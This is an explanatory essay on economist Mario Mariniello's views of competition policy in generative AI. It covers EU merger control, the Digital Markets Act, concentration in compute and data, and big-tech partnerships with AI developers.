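# Mario Mariniello on competition policy and market concentration in generative AI

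## Mariniello's work and the EU rules he writes about

Mario Mariniello is an economist and Senior Fellow at Bruegel, an economic policy think tank in Brussels. He studies competition in digital markets and the European Union's rules for them. Much of his work deals with market concentration, the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market, and with what public authorities can do about it. Concentration is now also a concern in generative AI, software that learns patterns from large amounts of text, images or sound and uses them to produce new content. A few companies supply most of the computing power it needs, and some of them also sell AI products that compete with their customers' products.

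### Career and writings

Mariniello specialises in industrial organisation, the study of how firms compete and how some gain power over prices. He received his doctorate in it from the European University Institute in Florence in 2008, according to *Mario Mariniello*, his profile at the think tank Bruegel. From 2007 to 2012 he worked in the European Commission's competition department on the Chief Economist Team, which advises on the economics of cases, and he joined Bruegel in October 2012, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mario Mariniello* page. He later returned to the Commission as digital adviser at its in-house think tank, the European Political Strategy Centre, and also worked on AI in workplaces at its employment department. In his writing, he criticises how the Commission, his former employer, enforces its rules.

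Mariniello has published no study devoted to competition in generative AI, so his position has to be pieced together from shorter works, most of them about other subjects. The most direct is a two-page comment for Bruegel, *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026), in which he predicts that leading AI developers will converge in ability and favours regulated access to the inputs they need. In *Reinforcing EU merger control against the risks of acquisitions by big tech* (2025), he proposes making the largest platforms prove that their acquisitions do no harm. In December 2021, he and Catarina Martins assessed for Bruegel which companies a planned EU law on digital platforms would cover. Several of his 2026 pieces discuss the AI Act, the EU's product-safety law for AI, and focus more on harm to users than on market power.

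Mariniello's textbook, *Digital Economic Policy* (2022), offers little evidence of his earlier views on AI competition. It covers online platforms and e-commerce in a part called "Digital Markets" but AI in "Digital Society", after chapters on employment, inequality and disinformation. It came out in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. No statement by him on AI competition from 2023 or 2024 is known. His Bruegel colleagues Carugati (2023), in *Competition in generative artificial intelligence foundation models*, and Martens (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy*, covered the subject in those years. Martens suggested that, if training costs keep growing exponentially, collaboration between big technology firms may have to take precedence over competition. Bruegel takes no institutional position, and nothing in Mariniello's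 own writing shows that he shares that view.

### What stands behind a chatbot's answer

A tenant who pastes her lease into a chatbot to ask whether the landlord may raise the rent is using an application. The firm that runs it may have built the underlying AI or may pay another firm to use it, and she may have found it as a feature of her phone or office software. *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024), a brief by officials of the Commission's competition department, cites the deal that brought Google's Gemini model to Samsung's Galaxy S24 phones. A place on the phone is valuable because many people never look for an alternative to what is already there.

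The application passes her question to a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many uses. The model computes the reply one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, and an application firm that rents a model usually pays by the token. There are now more models to rent. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024.

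This computing takes place in data centres, where most developers rent space from cloud companies. The three largest cloud providers had 74 percent of the world market in 2023, according to figures cited by the OECD. Young developers have often secured computing capacity by partnering with one of these providers, as OpenAI did with Microsoft in 2019 and Anthropic later did with Amazon.

Training and running large models depends on processors that do many calculations at once, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia had about 90 percent of the GPU market in 2023. A challenger needs years to develop a competing chip, and then has to persuade customers to leave the software they have built around Nvidia's.

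The developer needed data and skilled staff mostly before the tenant typed anything. It trained the model on an enormous amount of text, some free to collect and some licensed. Martens points out that copyright fees make affordable data even scarcer. Users' conversations can also help a developer improve the next version, so a service with more users gives its developer more data to learn from. People who can turn data and chips into a good model are also scarce. Kowalski and colleagues list technical expertise among the key inputs, alongside data, chips and cloud capacity.

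Some companies work at nearly all of these stages. In Bruegel's *Do AI markets create competition policy concerns?* (2020), Julia Anderson described Google as training its own algorithms on its own data, with its own chips, in its own cloud. Economists call this vertical integration. It can lower prices, because a single firm does not add a profit margin at each step. But if the tenant's chatbot belongs to a small firm that rents its model and computing power from a company with a rival chatbot, the supplier has a reason to treat its customer badly. EU law has three ways of dealing with such a supplier, which differ in when they apply and what the Commission has to prove.

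### Antitrust, merger control and the Digital Markets Act

If the supplier cuts the small firm off, or offers it computing power only on condition that it also buys data storage, the matter falls under antitrust, the rules on firms' conduct. The EU Treaty bans agreements that restrict competition and bans the abuse of a dominant position. The second ban is relevant here, and it applies once the conduct has begun. Being dominant is legal. To win an abuse case, the Commission normally has to define the market, show that the supplier dominates it, and show that the conduct is capable of shutting out competitors in a way that ordinary competition on price or quality would not. The supplier can reply that it had a legitimate reason.

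Anderson's Bruegel post gives a good example of a withheld input, in which a company holds the only labelled X-rays of a certain tumour, sells software that detects the tumour, and refuses to sell the images to a rival software maker. She thought that existing law could handle such refusals, as well as forced bundles, provided the firm had market power. Proving market power is much of the work in an antitrust case, and in a young market the evidence may be out of date by the time the Commission has collected it.

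If the supplier buys the small firm instead, merger control applies before the deal closes. The companies must notify the Commission and wait for clearance, and the Commission can prohibit the deal if it would significantly impede effective competition. Because the merged company does not exist yet, the Commission has to forecast how the deal would affect competition. The Commission also bears the burden of proof, so it loses if it cannot prove its case.

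Companies must notify the European Commission of a merger only if their turnover exceeds certain thresholds. Under the main test in the EU Merger Regulation, the companies must have combined worldwide sales of more than €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have sales of more than €250 million in the EU. Because the test ignores the purchase price, a start-up with a valuable model but hardly any revenue can be sold for billions without meeting it. Mariniello's merger brief shows how much this matters in digital markets generally. According to the summary in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Reinforcing EU merger control against the risks of acquisitions by big tech*, today's largest platforms have bought nearly 700 small companies since 2000, while the Commission received notice of only 19 attempted acquisitions. These figures alone don't show how many of the other deals would have raised competition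 concerns.

The third possibility is that the supplier also owns a popular search engine and lists its own services above the small firm's. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses this by imposing ongoing duties on gatekeepers, companies that control an important and entrenched route between businesses and users. Broadly, a company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it has EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The duties apply only to the "core platform services" for which the Commission has designated the company. Core platform services include search engines, social networks, operating systems and app stores, but how far the list extends to AI is disputed.

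After designation, the Commission only has to show that the gatekeeper broke a rule, without defining a market or demonstrating harm. One rule prohibits gatekeepers from favouring their own services in rankings, another from using business customers' private data to compete against those customers, and a third makes it easier for users to switch. Mariniello's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (Bruegel, 2026) puts the penalties at up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and up to 20 percent for repeated violations. Only the Commission can impose them. It issued its first decisions, against Apple and Meta, in 2025, so there is little experience yet to show how well the law works.

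The DMA's advantage over antitrust is speed, but its fixed prohibitions apply even where the conduct would have done no harm, or some good. Mariniello accepts this.

### Total gains and who receives them

Mariniello criticised the European Commission for presenting nearly every change to its digital rules, whether it tightens or loosens them, as good for everybody. He first made the argument in a journal article, *Efficiency and Distributive Goals in the EU Tech Regulatory Strategy* (Mariniello, 2025), and expanded on it that November in Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025). He was responding to the Commission's plan to lighten its digital rulebook. He looked at the impact assessments for 14 major digital initiatives since 2019 and found none that mentioned a possible negative effect on growth.

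Mariniello's own test separates a rule's efficiency effect, which enlarges the total value the economy produces, from its distributive effect, which changes who gets that value. The same rule can have both effects, and he wants legislators to look at them separately and, where possible, measure them.

Personalised pricing is one of Mariniello's examples. An online shop that knows a great deal about its customers can charge each of them close to the most they would pay. In an invented case, three customers value a product at €10, €7 and €4, and each unit costs the shop €1. If the shop must set one price, its best choice is €7. Two people buy, the shop earns €12, and the first customer is €3 better off because she would have paid €10, so the total gain is €15. If the shop can instead charge each customer the full amount they would pay, it sells to all three and earns €18. The total gain rises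 by €3, but the customers' share falls from €3 to nothing.

Under the efficiency standard, the shop should be free to discriminate. Mariniello doesn't object to a legislator forbidding it, as long as the legislator admits that this is a distributive choice. He reads the DMA's ban on self-preferencing in much the same way. The ban moves value from platforms to their rivals, and he concedes that it may not increase the total, since a platform that favours its own service sometimes serves consumers better. He calls such effects "mitigating" because they leave the business model unchanged. "Steering" effects redirect technology, as when EU privacy law leads start-ups to write software that uses less personal data.

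To formalise the argument, he imagines an economy that produces two public goods, productivity and "digital fairness", which includes privacy, safety, cybersecurity and consumer protection. If the rules are badly designed, better ones can deliver more of both. Once the rules are efficient, more of one means less of the other, and the right mix depends on what citizens want. He cites surveys in which Germans value privacy more than Americans do, and infers that part of the productivity gap between Europe and the United States reflects preference and would remain even under perfect regulation.

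In Mariniello's model, a rule is efficient if it raises the sum of productivity and digital fairness. The weakness of this test is that the two have no common unit, and he gives no weights for the indicators he proposes at the end of the brief. Two officials could therefore apply the test to the same rule and disagree about whether the total had grown. The test is more useful for promoting candour, because it requires the Commission to identify who loses from a rule.

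Mariniello's Bruegel brief presents competition rules as a case where both goals can be advanced together, because lower barriers to entry improve productivity and leave firms with less power to abuse. But he argues that regulators should stay out of problems that the market will solve by itself within a reasonable time. For example, he doubts that the AI Act needs to require high-risk systems to be accurate, because competition in AI system design is intense and developers already compete on accuracy. Yet later in the brief he says Europe is unlikely to match the American lead in technology, because large US AI firms have the data, the computing facilities and the economies of scale that go with them.

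## Whether control of compute, data and talent gives lasting market power

In a February 2026 comment for Bruegel, Mariniello briefly argued that a lead in the most capable AI models is probably temporary. Three months earlier, he had written that Europe was unlikely to match the American lead in technology. He infers "rapid convergence at the frontier" from two premises. The first is that computing efficiency rises exponentially, so developers need ever less computing power to reach a given result. The second is that developers cannot stop others from free riding on their work. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose success in early 2025 reportedly came from distillation, meaning that it trained its own model on the outputs of OpenAI's.

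Mariniello's policy advice relies on this conclusion. He wants regulated access to critical inputs, and says that such access to electricity and telecommunications let whole industries thrive. He would limit public investment in computing and cloud capacity to what the European economy needs to stay viable during a disruption. He favours open-source AI, and would put more effort into getting European industry to use AI than into building rivals to American developers.

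Convergence in model quality is weak evidence about market concentration. Suppose four developers sell equally good models and each has a quarter of the market. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares, which gives 2,500 here and 10,000 for a monopoly. If all four developers buy their chips from one company, the chip market scores 10,000 however similar the models are. The chip company can raise its price to all four because they have no other supplier.

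### Efficiency and free riding

Efficiency gains spread quickly, so a given level of ability soon takes less computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *Open-weight models* in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. But the frontier moves too, because leading developers apply the same efficiency gains to far more computing power. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that if a trick helps everyone equally, a tenfold gap in computing power stays tenfold. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

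Such a gap can be expressed as a delay. In an invented example, the leader's effective computing power (its hardware multiplied by how efficiently it uses that hardware) grows tenfold every year. A follower with a tenth of that power stays one year behind as long as both grow at the same pace. If copying quadruples the follower's efficiency relative to the leader's, the gap shrinks to 2.5-fold and the delay to a little under five months, but the follower still never catches up while both grow at the same pace.

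Mariniello's argument therefore depends mostly on free riding, which helps followers more than leaders. Developers do seem to free ride. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out why it works so well. Ho, who calls the evidence patchy, guesses that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Distillation doesn't take much data either. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

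Distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model trained on R1's outputs scored 62.1 percent with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion. Ho adds that models also learn to reason by trial and error, and that a follower has to pay for that training itself. Developers can also do more to prevent copying than Mariniello assumes, such as keeping their strongest models private or selling them only to selected customers.

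### How far behind the followers are

The top models are close in capability. Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. Astra averaged 17 points lower on hand-graded tasks from Epoch's own work. The gaps are larger further down the ranking. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.2 at 65 on its own index and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44, though that score excludes Meta's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Still, Meta is one of the biggest spenders on AI hardware, so a large budget does not guarantee a leading model.

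Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer a better test of convergence, because many of their developers have much less computing power than the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long ago a closed model first reached the score of today's best open ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, averaged a similar comparison over every day from January to late May. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared only cybersecurity skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separated public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Epoch AI has compared Chinese models, many of them open-weight, with American ones.

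| Source | Comparison | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro), 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo), same day | 177 days |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, 6 on a stricter test |
| Barry | Best open-weight model in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
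| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese against American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

The delay has not steadily declined. Epoch AI's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, was 64 days behind. The true delays are probably longer, since the leading developers also have models they haven't released. Mariniello is right that any one model's lead is short, but every frontier model on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States.

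In Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), Mariniello cited a more optimistic estimate, that China's best models were just two months behind. That fits Kimi on its release day but is well below the seven-month average. He used it to argue that strict rules do not keep a country from the frontier, and that resources, infrastructure and finance matter more. Private AI investment from 2013 to 2024 came to $471 billion in the United States, $119 billion in China and around $50 billion in the EU. If money matters that much, models will converge only among developers that can afford to compete, which is a narrower claim than the one he made in February.

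The value of a few months' lead depends on what customers will accept instead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, see strong rivalry, judging that open-weight models such as Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. They also report fears that models will become a commodity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader in September, at 60 percent of the price. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, but its ranking also shows closed models in the top four places. If customers can get something nearly as good for 40 percent less, that limits what the leader can charge. This is fairly good evidence of competition between models, but not of competition in the markets for the compute, data and talent that go into them.

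### Compute, data and talent

A developer can rent computing power, but only from a few companies. Three American companies control over 70 percent of the EU's cloud market, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for AI chips in 2023, and rivals have been building alternatives since. The cost of entering the cloud business at full scale keeps rising. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

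Renting also gets harder when capacity is short. By the same newsletter's estimate, the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. A cloud company that sells its own AI then has to choose whether to give capacity to its own products or its tenants'. Copying a rival's ideas doesn't remove the need for computing power. Ho found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more of it on experiments than on final training runs.

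Data is easier to share, because any number of developers can train on the same text at once. The obstacles are mostly legal and commercial. In his 2024 brief for Bruegel, Martens warned that copyright fees could push small developers out while the largest ones signed licensing deals with media companies. He wanted to abolish the right of European copyright holders to opt out of commercial AI training. Mariniello objects to the Commission's plan to relax limits on training with sensitive personal information, because it could weaken users' rights. Distillation lowers the barrier somewhat, because developers can train on the answers of a rival's model. Users' conversations are harder to obtain, and a new developer has few of its own.

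Firms can hire researchers away from each other, and those researchers take their knowledge with them. Some have left OpenAI for the French developer Mistral AI. Ideas also spread without anyone changing jobs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures, within seven months of its release. But an open labour market favours rich employers. Ho estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

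Mariniello's work on talent deals with academics in general, not AI engineers in particular. In 2025 he wrote for Bruegel about drawing researchers from American universities to Europe. Up to a fifth of those at the top universities had previously studied in Europe, and he thought they might be willing to return. A European start-up that wants to hire OpenAI's engineers would face a very different price.

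### Regulated access and Martens's objection

Computing power is the hardest of these inputs to copy, which makes it the obvious candidate for regulated access. Mariniello doesn't say which inputs he has in mind, who would set the price or who would get access first. Martens had explained two years earlier why those details are difficult. Only one party can use a processor at a time. If suppliers served customers in order of arrival, the first could buy the entire output and resell it. He found it hard to see how an auction would work, and quotas would require someone to decide how much each developer deserves. The antitrust doctrine that can force the owner of an essential facility to share it does not help, because hardware has no single source.

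The comparison with electricity is weak for the same reason. A local power grid is usually one network, and a regulator can make its owner carry other companies' power at a set price. AI computing has several suppliers and too little capacity, so a regulator requiring access would also have to decide who goes without. The comparison works better for a finished model, which can serve many firms at once, though every answer still uses some computing power. Access to models would fit Mariniello's wish that technology benefit "the entire downstream economy", but he doesn't say so explicitly.

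Martens also made a broader argument that runs against convergence. Training is a fixed cost that developers pay before they serve any customers. In 2024 he saw no sign of diminishing returns, and he calculated that a few more years of growth at the same pace would lead to a trillion-dollar computing facility, which no public budget could match. Start-ups at the frontier already had to give big technology firms access to their models in return for computing power, while competing with those firms' own models. If the big firms collaborated, they might need agreed rules for sharing infrastructure and data. Both Bruegel economists therefore see a role for rules on access, Mariniello because he wants to keep competition open and Martens because he doubts that even the largest firms can keep paying for training on their own.

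Spending has since grown much as Martens expected, although the $1 trillion projected for 2027 covers several companies and far more than training. The expected collaboration has not happened. OpenAI and Anthropic train separate models and were level on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, so the market has so far supported at least two leading developers.

Others think market concentration is already entrenched. *The Missing Ingredient for European Tech Sovereignty*, a Project Syndicate commentary that the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute posted in July 2026, argues that Europe's plans to reduce its dependence will fall short without equally ambitious efforts to curb concentration. The cloud figures support this view far better than the model rankings do.

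### European developers and foreign suppliers

These plans are the Tech Sovereignty Package, which the Commission presented in June 2026 to promote European technology and reduce dependence on American and Chinese companies (Bertuzzi, Euronews, 2026). It reserves some government cloud contracts for European providers, according to CER's *Should the EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package make Europe richer or safer?* (2026). Mariniello responded within days in *To achieve tech sovereignty, Europe must not mimic its rivals*, also for Bruegel. He accused Europe of copying its rivals' protectionism, which raises costs and invites retaliation.

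He had set out his reasons in February. He argued that a developer's nationality matters less than the rules it obeys, because European companies also pursue profit and can act against European values. He thinks the French company Capgemini arguably did so in a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. In his view, enforcing European law equally on all companies would therefore protect Europeans better than favouring domestic ones, including by relaxing merger control. He also expects larger gains from using AI than from developing it. The United States leads in development but has not yet worked out how to turn adoption into productivity, and European firms could adapt models to their own needs with small, specific datasets.

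Economists and lobbyists who start from different positions agree with parts of this. In October 2024, Martens recommended applications below the frontier because they need far less computing power. ITIF, an American think tank that wants Europe to work more closely with the United States, predicts in *The Case Against the EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) that protectionism would slow adoption without creating European champions.

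A supplier's nationality determines which government can cut off the supply, which is a reason not to treat it as secondary. Meyers (2026), in *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Package is about reducing risk, not building strength*, points to the US government's decision to stop Anthropic from giving foreign users its most advanced models. The EU can fine a supplier for what it does in Europe, but it cannot make the US government let that supplier sell there. Dinzeo (2026), in *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*, reported that Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior technology official, warned that such limits could harden Europe's stance.

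Mariniello's answer would presumably be the public computing reserve and open-source AI. A downloaded model keeps working whatever the US government decides, and on Raschka's measure the best one is only about three months behind. That model is Chinese, however, and its successors may not be open. Ho notes that Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires, so European developers could run these models but would struggle to rebuild them. They would also need chips and data centres to run them. Mariniello gives no figure for how much public capacity would keep the economy viable, so it is hard to tell his limited reserve from the larger programme he opposes.

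## Whether merger control reaches start-up acquisitions and AI partnerships

If followers keep catching up with the leaders, as Mariniello expects, a leader can respond by buying them. His merger brief of March 2025, written almost a year before his comment on AI, covers acquisitions in digital markets by the large platforms now under the DMA. He argues that the Commission never examines most of these acquisitions and may misjudge the rest because new markets are hard to predict.

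Mariniello doesn't treat all these purchases as harmful. According to the summary in PubAffairs Bruxelles, an established firm may buy a start-up to improve its own product, and the prospect of a sale can encourage innovation and attract venture capital. But the buyer may also want to remove a future challenger or stop competitors from using what the start-up supplies. For example, an AI developer could buy the company that labels its rivals' training data. Mariniello adds that the US government's efforts to shield American platforms from regulators make the platforms' market power more dangerous.

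### How many deals the Commission sees

Mariniello counts nearly 700 purchases. The other two counts are an earlier one by Carugati, in Bruegel's *Which mergers should the European Commission review under the Digital Markets Act?* (2022), and one in *Big Tech acquires a new company every 11 days* by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power.

| Count | Buyers | Period | Deals | Deals that reached the Commission |
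|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mariniello | Platforms now under the DMA | Since 2000 | Nearly 700 | 19 (about 3%) |
| Carugati | 13 likely gatekeepers | 1987 to July 2022 | 1,149 | 21 (about 2%) |
| SOMO | Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft | 2019 to January 2025 | At least 191 | 7 (about 4%), plus one abandoned deal |

The totals differ mainly because they cover different buyers and periods. Carugati wrote before the Commission had designated any gatekeepers, so he included every firm he thought might qualify, among them Oracle, SAP and Zoom. Mariniello used the actual list and counted only purchases of small companies. SOMO calls its total a minimum because commercial databases miss some deals. The three shares are similar, but they are not independent, because many deals appear in more than one count.

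A low share would matter little if the deals were harmless, and Carugati thought many were. He sorted 1,149 deals into groups and put 147 in the one for AI, data science and analytics. Most gatekeepers had bought companies in every group, which suggested to him that they wanted to add to their core products more than to remove competitors. Siri was an iPhone app with 250,000 downloads when Apple bought it in 2010, and Apple then gave it to all its users for free.

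Even a very expensive purchase can come close to escaping review. In 2025 SOMO warned that Alphabet's $32 billion takeover of Wiz, a cybersecurity company, might fall below the EU's turnover thresholds. The Wiz subsidiary that handled sales in the UK and the EU had reported turnover of £29 million. The EU later approved the takeover.

### Killer acquisitions

A killer acquisition is the purchase of a young firm to stop it from becoming a competitor. In a reverse killer acquisition, the buyer keeps the start-up's project and drops its own. Kowalski and colleagues list both among the main competition risks in generative AI.

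It is difficult to show how often this happens. SOMO found that 67 percent of the companies in its database no longer had their own website, but accepts that some survive as part of the buyer's products. It lists bluDiagnostics, which made a fertility-tracking device, as a possible killer acquisition. Amazon bought the company in 2020 and reportedly ended the project in November 2024. A buyer that intended to kill the product would probably not have kept it for four years, so the case looks at least as much like a failed project.

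The buyer's intentions may be unclear even from its own documents. Carugati gives the example of Beluga, a group messaging service that Meta bought in April 2011 with no plan to close it. Six months later, Beluga announced that it was shutting down because it duplicated parts of Facebook Messenger. Meta may have wanted to remove a competitor or to avoid running two similar services.

A ProMarket article explains that killer acquisitions are most common in pharmaceuticals, where it is easier to tell which products would have competed. Fewer digital deals fit the pattern, though the article warns that the risks may be just as high. In AI, the more likely danger may be that the buyer absorbs the start-up, so that its model survives in the buyer's products but other firms lose an independent supplier.

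### What the Illumina ruling took away

Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states refer deals below the EU turnover thresholds to the Commission. For three years from 2021, the Commission accepted these referrals even when a deal was too small for national merger control. On that basis, Carugati wrote in 2022 that the Commission could review any merger involving a gatekeeper.

The Commission used this power against Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, over its purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests with no sales in Europe. On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries cannot refer a deal to the Commission if they have no power to review it under their own law.

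Some countries can call in small deals, and they can still refer them to the Commission. Italy did so in October 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for managing AI chips, and the Commission approved the deal that December. *Killer acquisitions and merger control in the digital economy*, a student thesis on the ruling, describes a second route, through antitrust law. Under a 2023 judgment in a French case, Towercast, an authority can treat a dominant firm's purchase of a competitor as an abuse after the deal has closed. Referral depends on which countries the deal affects, and the antitrust route requires proof that the buyer is dominant.

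Mariniello's first remedy would close this gap for gatekeepers. The DMA already requires them to inform the Commission of planned mergers, but it doesn't give the Commission the power to review those mergers. He would amend the DMA so that the Commission could examine any acquisition by a gatekeeper, whatever the start-up's turnover.

### Who has to prove what

The power to review more deals might not change many outcomes by itself. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026) reports that the Commission approved over 99 percent of the cases it reviewed in the past ten years, 95 percent of them without conditions. At that rate, the Commission would have stopped fewer than seven of the nearly 700 purchases if it had reviewed them all.

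Mariniello's second, more radical remedy would make the gatekeeper prove that its acquisition does no harm. The buyer knows more than the Commission about the technology and its own plans, and having to prove its case would give it a reason to share that knowledge. The Open Markets Institute makes a similar proposal for all dominant buyers in *‘Magic Words’ Risk Undermining Significant Progress in Merger Review Guidelines*.

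In a hypothetical case, a cloud company wants to buy a start-up whose software moves AI models from one cloud to another. The evidence that the company would shut down the product is exactly as strong as the evidence that it would improve it. The Commission must approve the deal if it has to prove harm, but can block it if the buyer has to prove that there is no harm. Under the change, ambiguous documents like Meta's in the Beluga case would count against the buyer. The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence either way, which is common in a young market.

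Who bears the burden of proof makes no difference in a second hypothetical case. A deal has a 10 percent chance of costing users €1,000 million and is certain to bring them €50 million. The expected loss is €100 million, twice the gain. But if the standard of proof is "more likely than not", the Commission cannot prove harm that is only 10 percent likely, and the buyer can easily prove that harm is unlikely, so the deal goes through either way.

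Only a different standard of proof would stop this deal. The Commission could compare expected losses with expected gains, and would then block it if the chance of harm was above 5 percent. Alternatively, the law could require the buyer to show that serious harm was very unlikely, not merely less likely than not. The Commission moved the other way in its April 2026 draft merger guidelines, which wrote in the "more likely than not" standard, according to a law firm's summary published by Chambers, and left the burden of proving harm with the Commission.

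Purchases of small AI developers may often resemble the second case. Most start-ups never become serious challengers, so a particular one was unlikely to, but the loss to users could be very large if it would have. Comparing expected values would take this into account, but the Commission is badly placed to make the necessary estimates, and Mariniello points out that the decision is sensitive to them. The case above changes from a block to an approval if the chance of harm is 4 percent instead of 10.

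### Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection

EU merger control applies only if one company gains lasting control of another, meaning the ability to exercise decisive influence over it, whether through shares or contracts. A large technology company can therefore invest billions in an AI developer and supply it with computing power without having to notify regulators, as long as it does not gain that influence.

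Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by June 2024, according to an Associated Press report carried by Cheddar, *Euro monopoly watchdogs bare their teeth anew at Microsoft OpenAI deal*. It was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time, Fortune reported in *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment* (2024). In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Most of the board then left, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control*. The campaign group Article 19 argued in its *EU submission to European Commission on Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that these events, together with the exclusive terms, pointed to decisive influence over OpenAI.

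The Commission disagreed. Margrethe Vestager, then its competition chief, announced in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *EU regulators eye potential anti-competitive effects of Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*, she said the Commission would instead look at whether "certain exclusivity clauses" could harm competitors, which is an antitrust question.

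The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also found no merger to review, although British law covers "material influence" that falls short of control. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had gained such influence over OpenAI in 2019 and had not since gained control. Stanford Law School notes that Microsoft's possible role in Altman's return was one reason for the investigation. American law reaches further in one respect, because it can cover a purchase of shares or assets without a change of control, and almost anything can count as an asset. A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2024) gives the example of an exclusive licence to distribute a television series, which the American authorities examined as a merger.

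Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their ties. Under terms they announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts.

Microsoft took a different approach with Inflection, a smaller chatbot developer. In March 2024 it hired two of the founders and most of the staff, and paid to license Inflection's models. It bought no shares, but the Commission considered this a merger because Microsoft had obtained what it needed to take over Inflection's market position. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review the deal but withdrew their requests after the Illumina ruling, and the Commission took no decision. The UK authority also treated the hiring as a merger and cleared it.

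Kowalski and colleagues warn that hiring nearly all of a competitor's experts can in effect dissolve the competitor, and say that either merger control or antitrust may apply. After the Illumina ruling, the Commission could not use merger control against Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff because the sums were too small. It also could not use merger control against Microsoft's much larger partnership with OpenAI, because control had not changed hands.

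Mariniello has made no known statement about Microsoft's ties to OpenAI, and his publications page at Bruegel lists nothing on AI partnerships. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission's Template Relating to the Obligation to Inform* explains that the DMA requires gatekeepers to report only what the Merger Regulation defines as a merger. If Mariniello's remedy followed that wording, the Commission could have reviewed the Inflection deal, since Microsoft is a gatekeeper, and Microsoft would have had to show that the deal did no harm. The remedy would not have covered the OpenAI partnership or any purchase by a company that is not a gatekeeper, such as a chip maker with no platform.

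Legislators could extend the remedy to large minority stakes that come with exclusive supply contracts. This could discourage partnerships that help competition, as those that gave OpenAI and Anthropic their computing power arguably did. Kowalski and colleagues think such investments may help competition when they grant no exclusive rights. Exclusivity is therefore a better target than investment itself, and antitrust law can already address it, though more slowly.

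### Founders, investors and the Commission's workload

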